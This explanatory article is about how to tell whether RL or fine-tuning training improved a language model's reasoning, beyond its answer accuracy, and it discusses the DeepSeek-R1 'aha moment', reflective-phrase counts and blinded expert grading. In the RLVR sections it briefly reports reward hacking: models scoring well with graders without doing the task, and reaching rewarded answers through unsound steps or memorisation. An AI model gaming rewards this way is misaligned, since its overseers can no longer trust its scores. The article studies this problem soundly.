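# How to Tell Whether Training Improved a Model's Reasoning and Not Only Its Answers

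## What it means to say that training improved reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the question and on everything the model has written so far. Many current models write at length before they answer, and this intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers train models to write traces because models that do so solve more problems in mathematics, programming and logic. Papers on such training often report that it made the model reason better. As Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, those papers mostly measure final-answer accuracy, which is the share of problems on which the final answer matches the answer key, whatever the trace contains.

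There is a good theoretical reason to expect a trace to help a model reach its answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that a model carries out a fixed number of successive computing steps for each token, however hard the problem. By writing down partial results and reading them back, the model can use more tokens, and therefore more steps, on a harder problem. In an idealised mathematical setting, a model that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps. This result concerns what a trace can do, and a right answer does not show that a particular trace did it, because a model can also reach the answer by recalling it or by following a familiar association between words.

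### Two kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example texts, which in this field are usually written solutions. It raises the probability of each token in the examples, so the model learns the wording and layout of the solutions along with whatever mathematics they contain.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no written solutions. The model produces its own, an automatic check compares each final answer with the key, and the training makes the successful attempts more probable. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described the run that drew wide attention to the method. The model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 solutions to each question. Each solution earned one reward for a correct answer and another, of equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer between prescribed tags. The algorithm then converted the reward r of solution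 i into an "advantage",

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and made solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less so.

If three of the four solutions in a group are correct, the accuracy rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. (If all four have the right format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and doesn't change the advantages.) Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. A solution with sound reasoning gets the same 0.58 as one that reaches the right answer by mistake. As Samineni and colleagues note, RLVR also applies this advantage equally to every token of a solution, so it reinforces sound and unsound steps in the same solution equally.

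DeepSeek-AI deliberately left the reasoning trace unexamined. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model, and they had observed that models in long training runs find ways to score well with a learned grader without doing the task well. The choice worked in terms of accuracy. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

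The drawback is that the reward does not favour sound steps over unsound ones that reach the same answer. *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) describes this as a particular danger in problems whose answers are simple values, which a flawed trace can reach by luck. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), a model may even keep earning reward while relying systematically on wrong intermediate steps. In that paper's theoretical analysis, the outcome depends on the structure of the problem and on how good the model was before the training. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) provides some empirical evidence, using GPT-5-mini to grade traces that had all ended in the right answer. The grades were lower on problems that the trained model had seldom solved at the start, and on the problems that the paper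 classes as unlearnable, they did not improve with training. These grades are limited as evidence because they are one language model's assessment of another's text.

### Four ways to simplify a fraction

Suppose the task is to simplify 16/64, and the answer key holds 1/4. Here are four traces that reach it.

- Trace A: "16 divides both numbers. 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so the answer is 1/4."
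- Trace B: "Strike out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64. This leaves 1/4."
- Trace C: "To bring the fraction to its simplest form, observe that the digit 6 occurs both above and below the line, so that we may cancel it. Let me double-check: the 6 is gone from both numbers, and 1 and 4 have no common factor. The answer is therefore 1/4."
- Trace D has the same words as Trace A, but the model was already as likely to answer 1/4 before the first of them as after the last.

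All four are equally accurate, so RLVR would reward them equally. The false cancellation is an old curiosity of arithmetic. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use it in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate "numerical coincidence", one of six ways they saw a model reach right answers by unsound steps after RLVR.

"Reasoning quality" can mean any of four separate properties, and a claim that training improved it should specify which one. The most familiar is validity, which means that every step follows from what precedes it and the steps together establish the answer. Traces A and D are valid, but B and C are not, because striking out a digit is not division. Validity is hard to check at scale, so researchers often settle for coherence, a weaker property that requires only the absence of detectable local errors or contradictions. For example,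 "Both numbers are even, and 64 is larger than 16, so the answer is 1/4" contains only true statements, but they don't establish the answer.

Causal use means that the answer depends on the trace, so that changing or cutting the trace changes the answer. Traces A, B and C have causal use by assumption. If someone changed the second division in Trace A to "48 ÷ 16 = 3", the model would answer 1/3. Trace D lacks causal use, but its text is identical to Trace A's, so the difference can only be found by experimenting on the model. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut traces short and forced an early answer. On some tasks the cut made essentially no difference, which shows that traces like Trace D occur in practice.

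Sufficiency means that a separate reader can recover the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues test it by deleting the answer from the trace and giving the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without, to see whether the two replies agree. They call the measure permissive. With "1/4" deleted, Trace B is still sufficient because its instruction to strike out the sixes in 16 and 64 leads a reader to 1/4. All four traces are sufficient, including the unsound ones. A trace consisting only of "reduce the fraction to its lowest terms" would fail because it does not contain the numbers.

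A method is robust if it still works when the problem changes in ways that should not matter to a sound method. If 16/64 is replaced by 13/39, dividing by the common factor gives 1/3, which is right, but striking out the threes gives 1/9. Leaving out zeros and fractions such as 22/22, there are 720 fractions in which the last digit of a two-digit numerator is also the first digit of a two-digit denominator, as in 16/64. Striking out the shared digit gives the right value for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. We don't know whether the method behind Trace D's answer is robust, because the trace did not produce the answer and its text does not show what did.

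| | Right answer | Validity | Causal use | Sufficiency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Trace B | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Trace C | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Trace D | yes | yes | no | yes | unknown |

The rows for Traces B and C are the same. A stylistic change alters wording, length, layout, tone or signs of reflection but leaves all four properties as they were. A training run that turned Trace B into Trace C would have made only a stylistic change. Readers may well prefer the result, and they may not notice the error. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells the story of a lecturer, Haim Shapira, who cancelled the sixes in 16/64 before a class of engineering students and waited more than a minute and a half for someone to comment. Studies that use raters often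 add blinding, which means hiding from the raters which model or stage of training produced a text. Blinding removes prejudice about the source, but raters can still be influenced by polish. Replacing them with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, does not help if the judge also favours polished text.

The traces in the table also differ in faithfulness. A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A trace can be faithful without being valid, like Trace B, or valid without being faithful, like Trace D. Nwadike and colleagues therefore distinguish the two, and consider validity more directly relevant to reasoning ability. Papers measure faithfulness in several ways that do not always agree. Some test whether the answer depends on the trace, which is called causal use. Others test whether the trace mentions every influence on the answer, which is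 a much stricter requirement.

### Having good reasons and using them

Philosophers have long studied the difference between Trace A and Trace D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* is about the relation between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it, as opposed to other good reasons the person merely has. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, compare having good reasons for a belief but holding it for bad ones to doing the right thing for the wrong reasons, and add that a bad basis does not make a belief false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who believes two propositions from which a third follows, but comes to believe the third out of wishful thinking. His belief is unjustified because, although he has excellent grounds for it, he did not form the belief because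 of them.

The most common account of the relation between a reason and the belief based on it is causal. In Kevin McCain's version, roughly, a reason is a cause of a belief if intervening on the reason would change the belief. Researchers apply the same test when they cut a model's reasoning trace short to see whether its answer changes. Keith Lehrer disputed that the reason has to be a cause. He imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading, and who then finds a complicated argument that really does show it. Strong emotion keeps the argument from moving him, so only the cards sustain his belief, yet Lehrer held that the argument can give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing. The dispute matters less for claims about training, because those claims are already causal. If accuracy rose because the written reasoning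 got better, the trace must affect the answer.

Goldman's own theory, reliabilism, poses a harder challenge. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs, so a reliabilist will ask what reasoning quality adds once a model reliably gives right answers across cases. Part of the reply is that reliability depends on which cases are counted. Critics of reliabilism call this the generality problem, because the process behind any single belief belongs to many types, wide and narrow, each with its own success rate. Striking out digits, for example, is perfectly reliable on a test made up of the four lucky fractions. Final-answer accuracy is reliability over the problems in the test, so a reliabilist who cares about other problems should ask for robustness.

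Validity matters, then, because it is evidence about cases that nobody has tested. One can prove that dividing numerator and denominator by a common factor preserves the value of every fraction, which no score on a finite test could establish. Causal use and sufficiency matter for a more practical reason. Somebody who must decide whether to trust a particular answer, or find the mistake in it, needs a trace that is complete and that the answer depends on. Laurence BonJour's objection to reliabilism supports this point. He imagines a clairvoyant, Norman, who is reliably right about where the President is but has no reason to trust his clairvoyance, and BonJour denies that Norman's belief is justified. A reliabilist can dispute that verdict, but a user who has only accurate answers and traces that those answers don't depend on must still rely entirely on the model's track record.

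### What a score stands for

Psychologists faced a related problem in testing things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The term "construct validity", which goes back to Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, refers to whether a test measures what it is named after. (This property of tests is unrelated to the validity of a trace.) In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use as an example in *Measuring what Matters*, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers, and the score counts exact matches with the answer key. Their 29 reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes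 that researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself. Researchers disagree about how to establish the link between the two. On one of three accounts that *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes, scores on a reasoning test must correlate with measures of other constructs in the pattern that theory predicts. Repeating the test can't establish the link, because inconsistent results are random error, while a measure that captures the wrong thing has systematic error, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. Averaging over more problems reduces only the random error.

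### Rival explanations of a higher score

A trained model may outscore its starting model, or produce traces that raters prefer, because it reasons better. Anyone who claims this has to rule out five other explanations: changed style, better formatting, more attempts, memorised test items, and better selection among solutions that the starting model could already produce.

Traces B and C differ only in style, which can distort any measure that relies on a reader's impression. Style can also change independently of accuracy. When DeepSeek-AI trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it added a reward for keeping the trace in one language, which made the traces more readable and the model slightly less accurate. The "aha moment" that *DeepSeek-R1* reports, a sudden increase in the word "wait", is at least a change in wording.

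Formatting directly affects the score. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, and that 21.1% required structured output, which can itself be difficult for models to produce. If a starting model correctly works out the fraction but writes "0.25", or puts 1/4 outside the box that the checking program reads, the program may mark the answer wrong. RLVR rewards correct formatting, by design in R1-Zero's case, so part of a gain may come from problems that the starting model could already solve but answered in the wrong format.

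Extra attempts can raise a model's score without further training. R1-Zero averaged 77.9% on the AIME with a single answer per problem, and 86.7% when DeepSeek-AI took the most common of 16 answers. A fair comparison therefore gives both models the same number of attempts. It should also account for the length of each trace, because a long trace can contain several attempts in sequence.

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two degrees of memorisation. In the stronger, the test questions or near copies of them were in the training data. In the milder, the model has seen thousands of problems of the same type, so a new one takes little more than applying a familiar pattern. Mang and colleagues looked for stored answers by making a model reply without a reasoning trace and collecting its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark.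 AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 blind guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems on which the model's trace had jumped to a correct result without deriving it, against 63% of those on which the trace had other kinds of flaw. Clues in the question may also narrow the plausible answers. The researchers call memorisation a likely contributor but do not claim to have proved it.

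Better selection is the hardest of the five to classify. Suppose that on 13/39 the starting model divides properly in two attempts out of ten and strikes out the threes in the other eight, and that RLVR reverses the proportions. Accuracy on this problem rises from 20% to 80%, although the starting model could already do everything the trained model does. Given ten attempts, it had an 89% chance of finding the right answer at least once. Researchers look for selection with pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k sampled attempts gives the right final answer. Samineni and colleagues cite work in which starting models overtook their trained versions as k grew. Whether selection refutes a claim of better reasoning depends on how the claim is worded. In this example, a paper could fairly report that the model reasons validly more often than before, but not that training taught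 it a new way to solve the problem.

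## Showcased examples and counts of reflective phrases

Papers that claim better reasoning often print a trace in which the trained model appears to catch its own mistake. Many also report how often the model writes reflective words such as "wait" and how long its traces are. This evidence is easy to collect and persuasive, but it is the weakest in common use because it measures none of the four properties of reasoning quality. For example, "Let me double-check" in Trace C would add to a count of reflective phrases, although the check that follows misses the false cancellation.

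### The "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1

The best-known showcased trace is in *DeepSeek-R1*, which later appeared in the journal *Nature*. An intermediate version of R1-Zero was working on this problem: for a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared both sides twice and obtained

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0.

After a passage that the paper omits, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and began squaring both sides again. The excerpt stops there, before the model gives an answer.

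DeepSeek-AI uses the term "aha moment" for two things. One is this trace, in which, according to the caption, the model "learns to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone". The other is a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait" during training, which the researchers call "a distinct change in reasoning patterns" and present as a sign that the model was developing advanced strategies by itself. Later papers restated both as the appearance of a new ability. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) summarises the report as describing the "emergence" of an ability to reconsider earlier text. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes a model that "spontaneously learns to pause and re-evaluate its reasoning".

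The printed trace does not show that the interruption helped. The algebra before it is correct, and a solver could have finished from there by factoring the quartic into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a). Only the first factor leads to a solution of the original equation, and the answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The steps after the interruption repeat the ones before it. A reader can't tell whether the model made a mistake in the omitted passage and then noticed it.

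The trace also doesn't show how common such interruptions were. Under the settings reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero wrote 512 solutions at each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in all. A behaviour that occurs once in a million solutions would appear about five times in such a run, and researchers looking for a striking example could print one of them.

### Counting the words

Counting reflective words in all traces avoids the problem of selecting examples. DeepSeek-AI asked three experts to suggest such words and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training.

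Several reflective phrases are ordinary words, and a longer text will contain more of them whatever its subject. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset to R1-Zero and its starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero's correct responses averaged 4,965 characters, eight times the starting model's 621, and its incorrect responses were longer by nearly the same factor. The phrase counts and response lengths come from different sets of problems, so the comparison is rough, but it is possible that reflective words became no more common per line of text.

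*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the word "wait", by contrast, was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Longer responses alone would not produce that pattern. But at step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum solution length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the researchers attribute a jump in both accuracy and length to this change. The spike in "wait" therefore nearly coincides with another cause of higher accuracy.

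Reflective words are also poor indicators of reflection. Liu and colleagues left "wait" and "try again" out of their list because these often gave false positives. Even "check again", which they kept, appeared in a response that merely described a routine of increasing a number k and testing each value. The choice of words also affects comparisons between models, because Llama models often wrote "think again" while the DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate". A model can also correct itself without any of the usual phrases. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, cite a replication of R1-style training in which the model showed complex self-correction but never adopted the human-sounding tone.

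Training a model to write reflective phrases is easy. In one experiment, *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) built SFT examples by joining a wrong solution to a right one with a sentence that begins "Wait, perhaps we could consider it from a different perspective". A model trained on these examples will learn to write the sentence whether or not it learns to detect errors. Because the wrong solution always comes first, the model could even learn to produce a wrong attempt as part of the format.

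### What the starting model already wrote

Reflective phrases should at least be absent before training if they are to count as evidence of what training did. Liu and colleagues looked for them in models before any reinforcement learning, using a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini classification. Nearly all of these models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, already produced some self-reflection. One DeepSeek-V3-Base response contains "Aha! I can use this", and another, on Pascal's triangle, contains "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

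R1-Zero reflected more often than its starting model, which fits the description of RLVR as better selection. The starting model already reflected, so the behaviour did not first emerge during training.

### Why longer traces need not mean more thought

A longer trace gives a model more computing steps, so growth in length could be a real part of an improvement, but it could also be a by-product of the training formula. R1-Zero was trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which in its usual form divides each solution's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the solution. The wrong solution in the earlier example has an advantage of −1.73, so each token receives −0.0173 if the solution has 100 tokens, but only −0.00173 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong solutions less per token than short ones. Among right solutions, it favours short ones.

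Liu and colleagues removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, then trained a small Qwen model with each version of the formula and found similar accuracy. With the original formula, responses kept growing even after the reward had begun to level off. The corrected version limited this growth and made wrong responses much shorter. At least some of the extra length in such runs therefore did not come from better reasoning. It is uncertain how much of R1-Zero's growth this explains, because *DeepSeek-R1* prints the formula without the division by length, and the effect depends on whether DeepSeek-AI's code included it.

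### Do reflective traces reach more right answers?

A more informative test compares the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. Liu and colleagues made this comparison for each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampling 100 responses per question. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. So they were more accurate on slightly more than half, but chance would produce a similar split if reflection made no difference.

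*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* reports a less favourable result for models that handle both images and text. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each problem in MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, and searched for phrases such as "re-evaluate" and "re-check". They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two models that other groups had trained from it using GRPO.

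| Model | Frequency of reflective phrases | Accuracy when they appear | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (starting model) | 6.07 | 20.17% | 24.87% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6.59 | 18.98% | 26.61% |
| MM-Eureka | 11.98 | 18.68% | 28.36% |

The trained models wrote more reflective phrases and were more accurate overall, but they were less accurate than the starting model on responses containing those phrases. A paper that reported only the first and last columns would seem to show that reflection improved the model.

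But models may reflect mostly on hard problems, so the middle column does not show that reflection is harmful. Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces on easy problems and 1,000 on hard ones, and that reflection helps on both. On the easy problems, it reflects in 100 traces and gets 95% of them right, against 90% of the rest. On the hard ones, it reflects in 500 and gets 30% right, against 20% of the rest. When the two sets are pooled, the reflective traces are right 41% of the time and the others 65%, so reflection appears to lower accuracy.

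### The Illusion of Insight

The largest study of the question is by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They define an "aha" event for a particular problem and a particular checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training. Three conditions must hold:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's accuracy on the problem was below a threshold.
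2. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of its traces that contained a shift in reasoning was below a second threshold.
3. At the current checkpoint, traces with a shift are more accurate than the model's traces on that problem as a whole, by more than a third threshold.

A shift requires both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and a material change, such as a new method or the rejection of an earlier result. A keyword filter searched for cues, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, classified whether the change was material. Its labels matched the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The annotators agreed less with one another, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.42, so the concept itself is somewhat unclear. Twenty traces are also very few for validating a judge that labelled over a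 million.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour. They also used it to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, but only on mathematics. They tested the smallest model at 20 checkpoints and the larger two at 10, sampling eight traces per problem at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks its next token. The mathematics test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

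Shifts occurred in 6.31% of all traces and did not become more frequent with training. Events that met all three conditions were rarer, occurring in 1.79% of the smallest model's samples. That model was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without. This contrast is often quoted but misleading, because about 83% of the model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. The results for each task are more useful. The last column below comes from a statistical model that compares traces on the same problem.

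| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Difference on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +3.3 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% | −8.3 points |
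| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% | −5.3 points |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap shrinks from 38 points to 8 when attempts at the same problem are compared, so most of the raw difference arose because shifts cluster on hard problems. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because, even on a single problem, some attempts go wrong early, and changing course makes the most sense in those attempts. The prompts strengthened this link by telling the model to try again if it spotted an error. Finding out whether a shift helped requires intervening on the trace to see how it would have ended without the shift.

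d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did carry out one experiment that manipulates reflection. After a model had answered, they queried it again with the added sentence "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones.

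The 8.41-point gain covers all 320,000 pairs of first and second answers, although the paper's summary links it to high uncertainty. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is near zero when the model gives almost all the probability to one next token and higher when it spreads the probability over many. In a larger set of 464,000 pairs, the most uncertain fifth gained 15.38 points and the rest gained 5.82. Part of that difference may be regression to the mean, because the researchers chose the uncertain fifth based on the first trace. Some of those first traces were probably unlucky, so a fresh attempt would tend to do better even without the added sentence. The researchers report no second pass without the sentence, which would have measured this. The sentence's effect also varied by model, raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 5.97 points and lowering Llama's by 4.19.

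### How far the negative results reach

These findings undermine the use of reflective phrases as evidence of better reasoning, but they do not show that reflection is useless in strong models. The training runs raised accuracy in mathematics by only 4 to 8 points, whereas R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62. Shifts also did not become more frequent, so the runs did not reproduce the growth in reflection that made R1-Zero famous.

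d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 itself, and found an accuracy of 20% on mathematics traces with a shift and 54% on those without. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports 97.3% for the same model on the same 500 problems. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that the mathematics prompt imposed a limit of 750 tokens, which is very short for a model that normally writes thousands. Under such a limit, a model that stops to reconsider may run out of room before it can benefit.

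Yang and colleagues argue that reflecting in a human-sounding tone helps models avoid "reasoning collapse", in which a model mixes languages or repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. They compared models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs with ordinary instruction-following models of the same size. The first group began sentences with words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Okay", and the second with words like "First" and "Determine". However, the two groups differed in their whole training as well as in tone. Models that learn from R1's outputs also learn its problem-solving methods, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the tone caused the benefit.

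### What examples can establish

A single trace can prove that a behaviour exists. The "aha" trace proves that R1-Zero sometimes interrupted itself and started again, and the responses that Liu and colleagues printed from DeepSeek-V3-Base refute the idea that only reinforcement learning could produce reflective phrases. Examples also suggest hypotheses, and fewer researchers would have thought to measure shifts without the trace in *DeepSeek-R1*. But a claim that training improved reasoning needs a rate and a comparison, and an example can't provide either.

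Printing randomly selected traces would let readers roughly estimate how common a feature is in a model's reasoning. If a paper prints 20 randomly drawn traces and none contains an unsound step, a reader can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of the model's traces do. That bound is loose, but hand-picked traces provide none. To compare the starting model with the trained model, authors could print random traces from both on the same problems, with the same prompt and length limit. The starting model's traces would show whether it already used the method that the authors credit to the training.

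Printed failures are just as useful, because they show readers what a phrase count includes. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* prints a response in which the model re-evaluates its work and continues to reason from things that are not in the picture. Printed examples can also expose faults in the scoring. One "aha" event in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's paper rests on a single trace out of eight, and their records count that trace as correct. The answer printed with it is −1/27, but the problem asks for a sum of absolute values of whole numbers, which cannot be negative or a fraction.

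## Blinded ratings by experts

The most direct way to judge randomly drawn traces is to have subject experts read them without knowing which model wrote them. Their ratings can measure validity but not causal use, because the text doesn't show whether the model relied on the written reasoning to reach its answer.

### How a rating study works

Suppose researchers claim that RLVR improved a model's mathematical reasoning. To test this, they draw problems at random and collect one trace per problem from the starting model and one from the trained model, with the same prompt and length limit. Raters who notice a wrong answer tend to mark down the reasoning that led to it, so the ratings would partly measure accuracy again. The researchers can avoid this by comparing only problems on which both traces reach the right answer, but this leaves out most of the hard problems.

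Next, the researchers remove model names and any tags that only one model uses, and they show the two traces in random order because raters may favour whichever they read first. In a double-blind study, the staff who deal with the raters also don't know which model wrote each trace, so they can't reveal it.

If the rubric has raters choose the trace with better reasoning, each rater will apply their own idea of "better", and Trace C may well beat Trace B. Raters judge validity when they instead have to mark the first step that does not follow, or write "none", and other people can check their answers.

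At least two raters should grade some of the traces independently, so that the researchers can see how far the verdicts depend on the rater. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead when most traces get the same verdict. Two raters who each approve 95% of traces at random will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

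For the two random raters, it is zero.

The analysis should compare the two traces on each problem. Suppose there are 100 problems, and on 72 of them the traces are both valid or both invalid. Those 72 don't favour either model. Of the other 28, suppose only the trained model's trace is valid on 20, and only the starting model's on 8. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.6% of the time. Ten ratings of each pair would make the verdicts more reliable, but the sample size would still be 100 problems.

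### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus*, by Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), is a good model for such a study. They collected 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, and 13 judges graded them over four weeks. The judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. Each judge saw the problem, an official solution if there was one, and the proof without the model's name, then marked the proof correct or incorrect and wrote a justification. Judges could also abstain or flag a verdict as uncertain, and they flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs.

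Four experienced judges first tested the rubric on about 300 proofs, grading roughly 35% of them twice, and the researchers used the disagreements to clarify the instructions. Under the final version, a proof is correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points in a competition. A proof fails if a step described as trivial isn't, but it can pass with a small arithmetic error, so "correct" is a slightly weaker standard than "valid". The judges graded the proofs that the models wrote for readers, which may not match the reasoning traces the models wrote beforehand.

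For 112 of the problems, which come from a benchmark with short final answers, the judges graded only solutions that had reached the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its final-answer accuracy when the researchers also required a correct proof, and o3 lost almost 30%, although the two models' final-answer accuracy was similar. Models with similar final-answer accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how often their proofs are correct. These figures describe models from 2025, and newer models may do much better.

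The corpus compares finished models, so it doesn't show what any training did. The same procedure would test a claim about training if the proofs came from one model before and after that training.

### How often the judges were wrong

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. Dekoninck and colleagues convert this figure into an error rate by assuming that each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other. Because there are only two verdicts, the judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

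0.904 = (1 − p)² + p².

This rearranges to 2p² − 2p + 0.096 = 0, so p = (1 − √0.808)/2, or about 5%. (The other solution, 95%, would mean that the judges were nearly always wrong.) The agreement rate has a margin of error of 2.6 points, which puts p between about 4% and 7%. Across the corpus, 43% of the proofs are correct. If the double-graded proofs have the same share, chance agreement would be 51% and kappa about 0.80. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, the annotators who looked for shifts in reasoning had an average kappa of only 0.42, so experts seem to agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than on whether a model has shifted its reasoning.

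The formula also assumes that judges are as likely to reject a sound proof as to approve a flawed one, but most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If judges never reject a sound proof but miss the flaw in an unsound one with probability q, and 60% of the proofs are unsound, they disagree on a share 0.6 × 2q(1 − q) of all proofs. Setting this to 0.096 gives a q of about 9%, so the same agreement rate is compatible with a judge approving about one flawed proof in eleven.

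The assumption that the judges err independently is more serious. If both judges miss a subtle flaw, they agree, and the formula counts their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Shared information can have a similar effect. After several hundred proofs, the judges began to see a list of possible problems with each proof, written by o4-mini, one of the six models under test. Two judges who have read the same list are not fully independent, even though the researchers found that the human verdicts did not move significantly closer to o4-mini's own.

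An error rate of 5% matters little compared with o3's loss of almost 30%. It matters more when the claimed improvement is only a few points, especially if one model's errors are harder to find. If 40% of the traces are unsound both before and after training, but raters miss the flaws in 5% of the starting model's unsound traces and 20% of the trained model's, they will report that validity rose from 62% to 68%, even with perfect blinding.

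### When style gives away the source

Removing a model's name does little to blind judges who can recognise its writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited one geometry problem from 2004 in more than 15 of the corpus's solutions, often for tasks unrelated to geometry, and no other model did this. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, 114 contained an explicit admission of failure, and o3 wrote 109 of these. A judge who had noticed either pattern could have identified the model.

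Blinding is even more likely to fail in comparisons before and after training, because training can change many traces in the same way. For example, R1-Zero's correct responses were eight times as long as its starting model's. A rater who knows the study is about training can easily infer that a long trace full of "wait" comes from the trained model, and may then rate it according to what they expect training to do.

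Researchers can test the blinding by asking raters to guess which model produced each trace. They should ask after the grading, so that raters don't look for clues while they grade. If each pair has one trace from each model, a rater with no information will be right about half the time. In 200 guesses about separate pairs, 115 or more correct would be fairly strong evidence that something revealed the source.

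Raters may identify the source of a trace from its quality. Those who expect training to help will attribute the better trace to the trained model, and if training did help, they will often be right even when the style gives no clue. Drug trials have the same problem when patients infer from their recovery that they received the drug. One remedy is to count only guesses about pairs in which both traces are valid, so that validity can't be the clue. Another useful check is to compare raters who guessed right with raters who guessed wrong. If those who guessed wrong prefer the starting model's traces, believing they came from the trained model, the ratings reflect expectations about the source.

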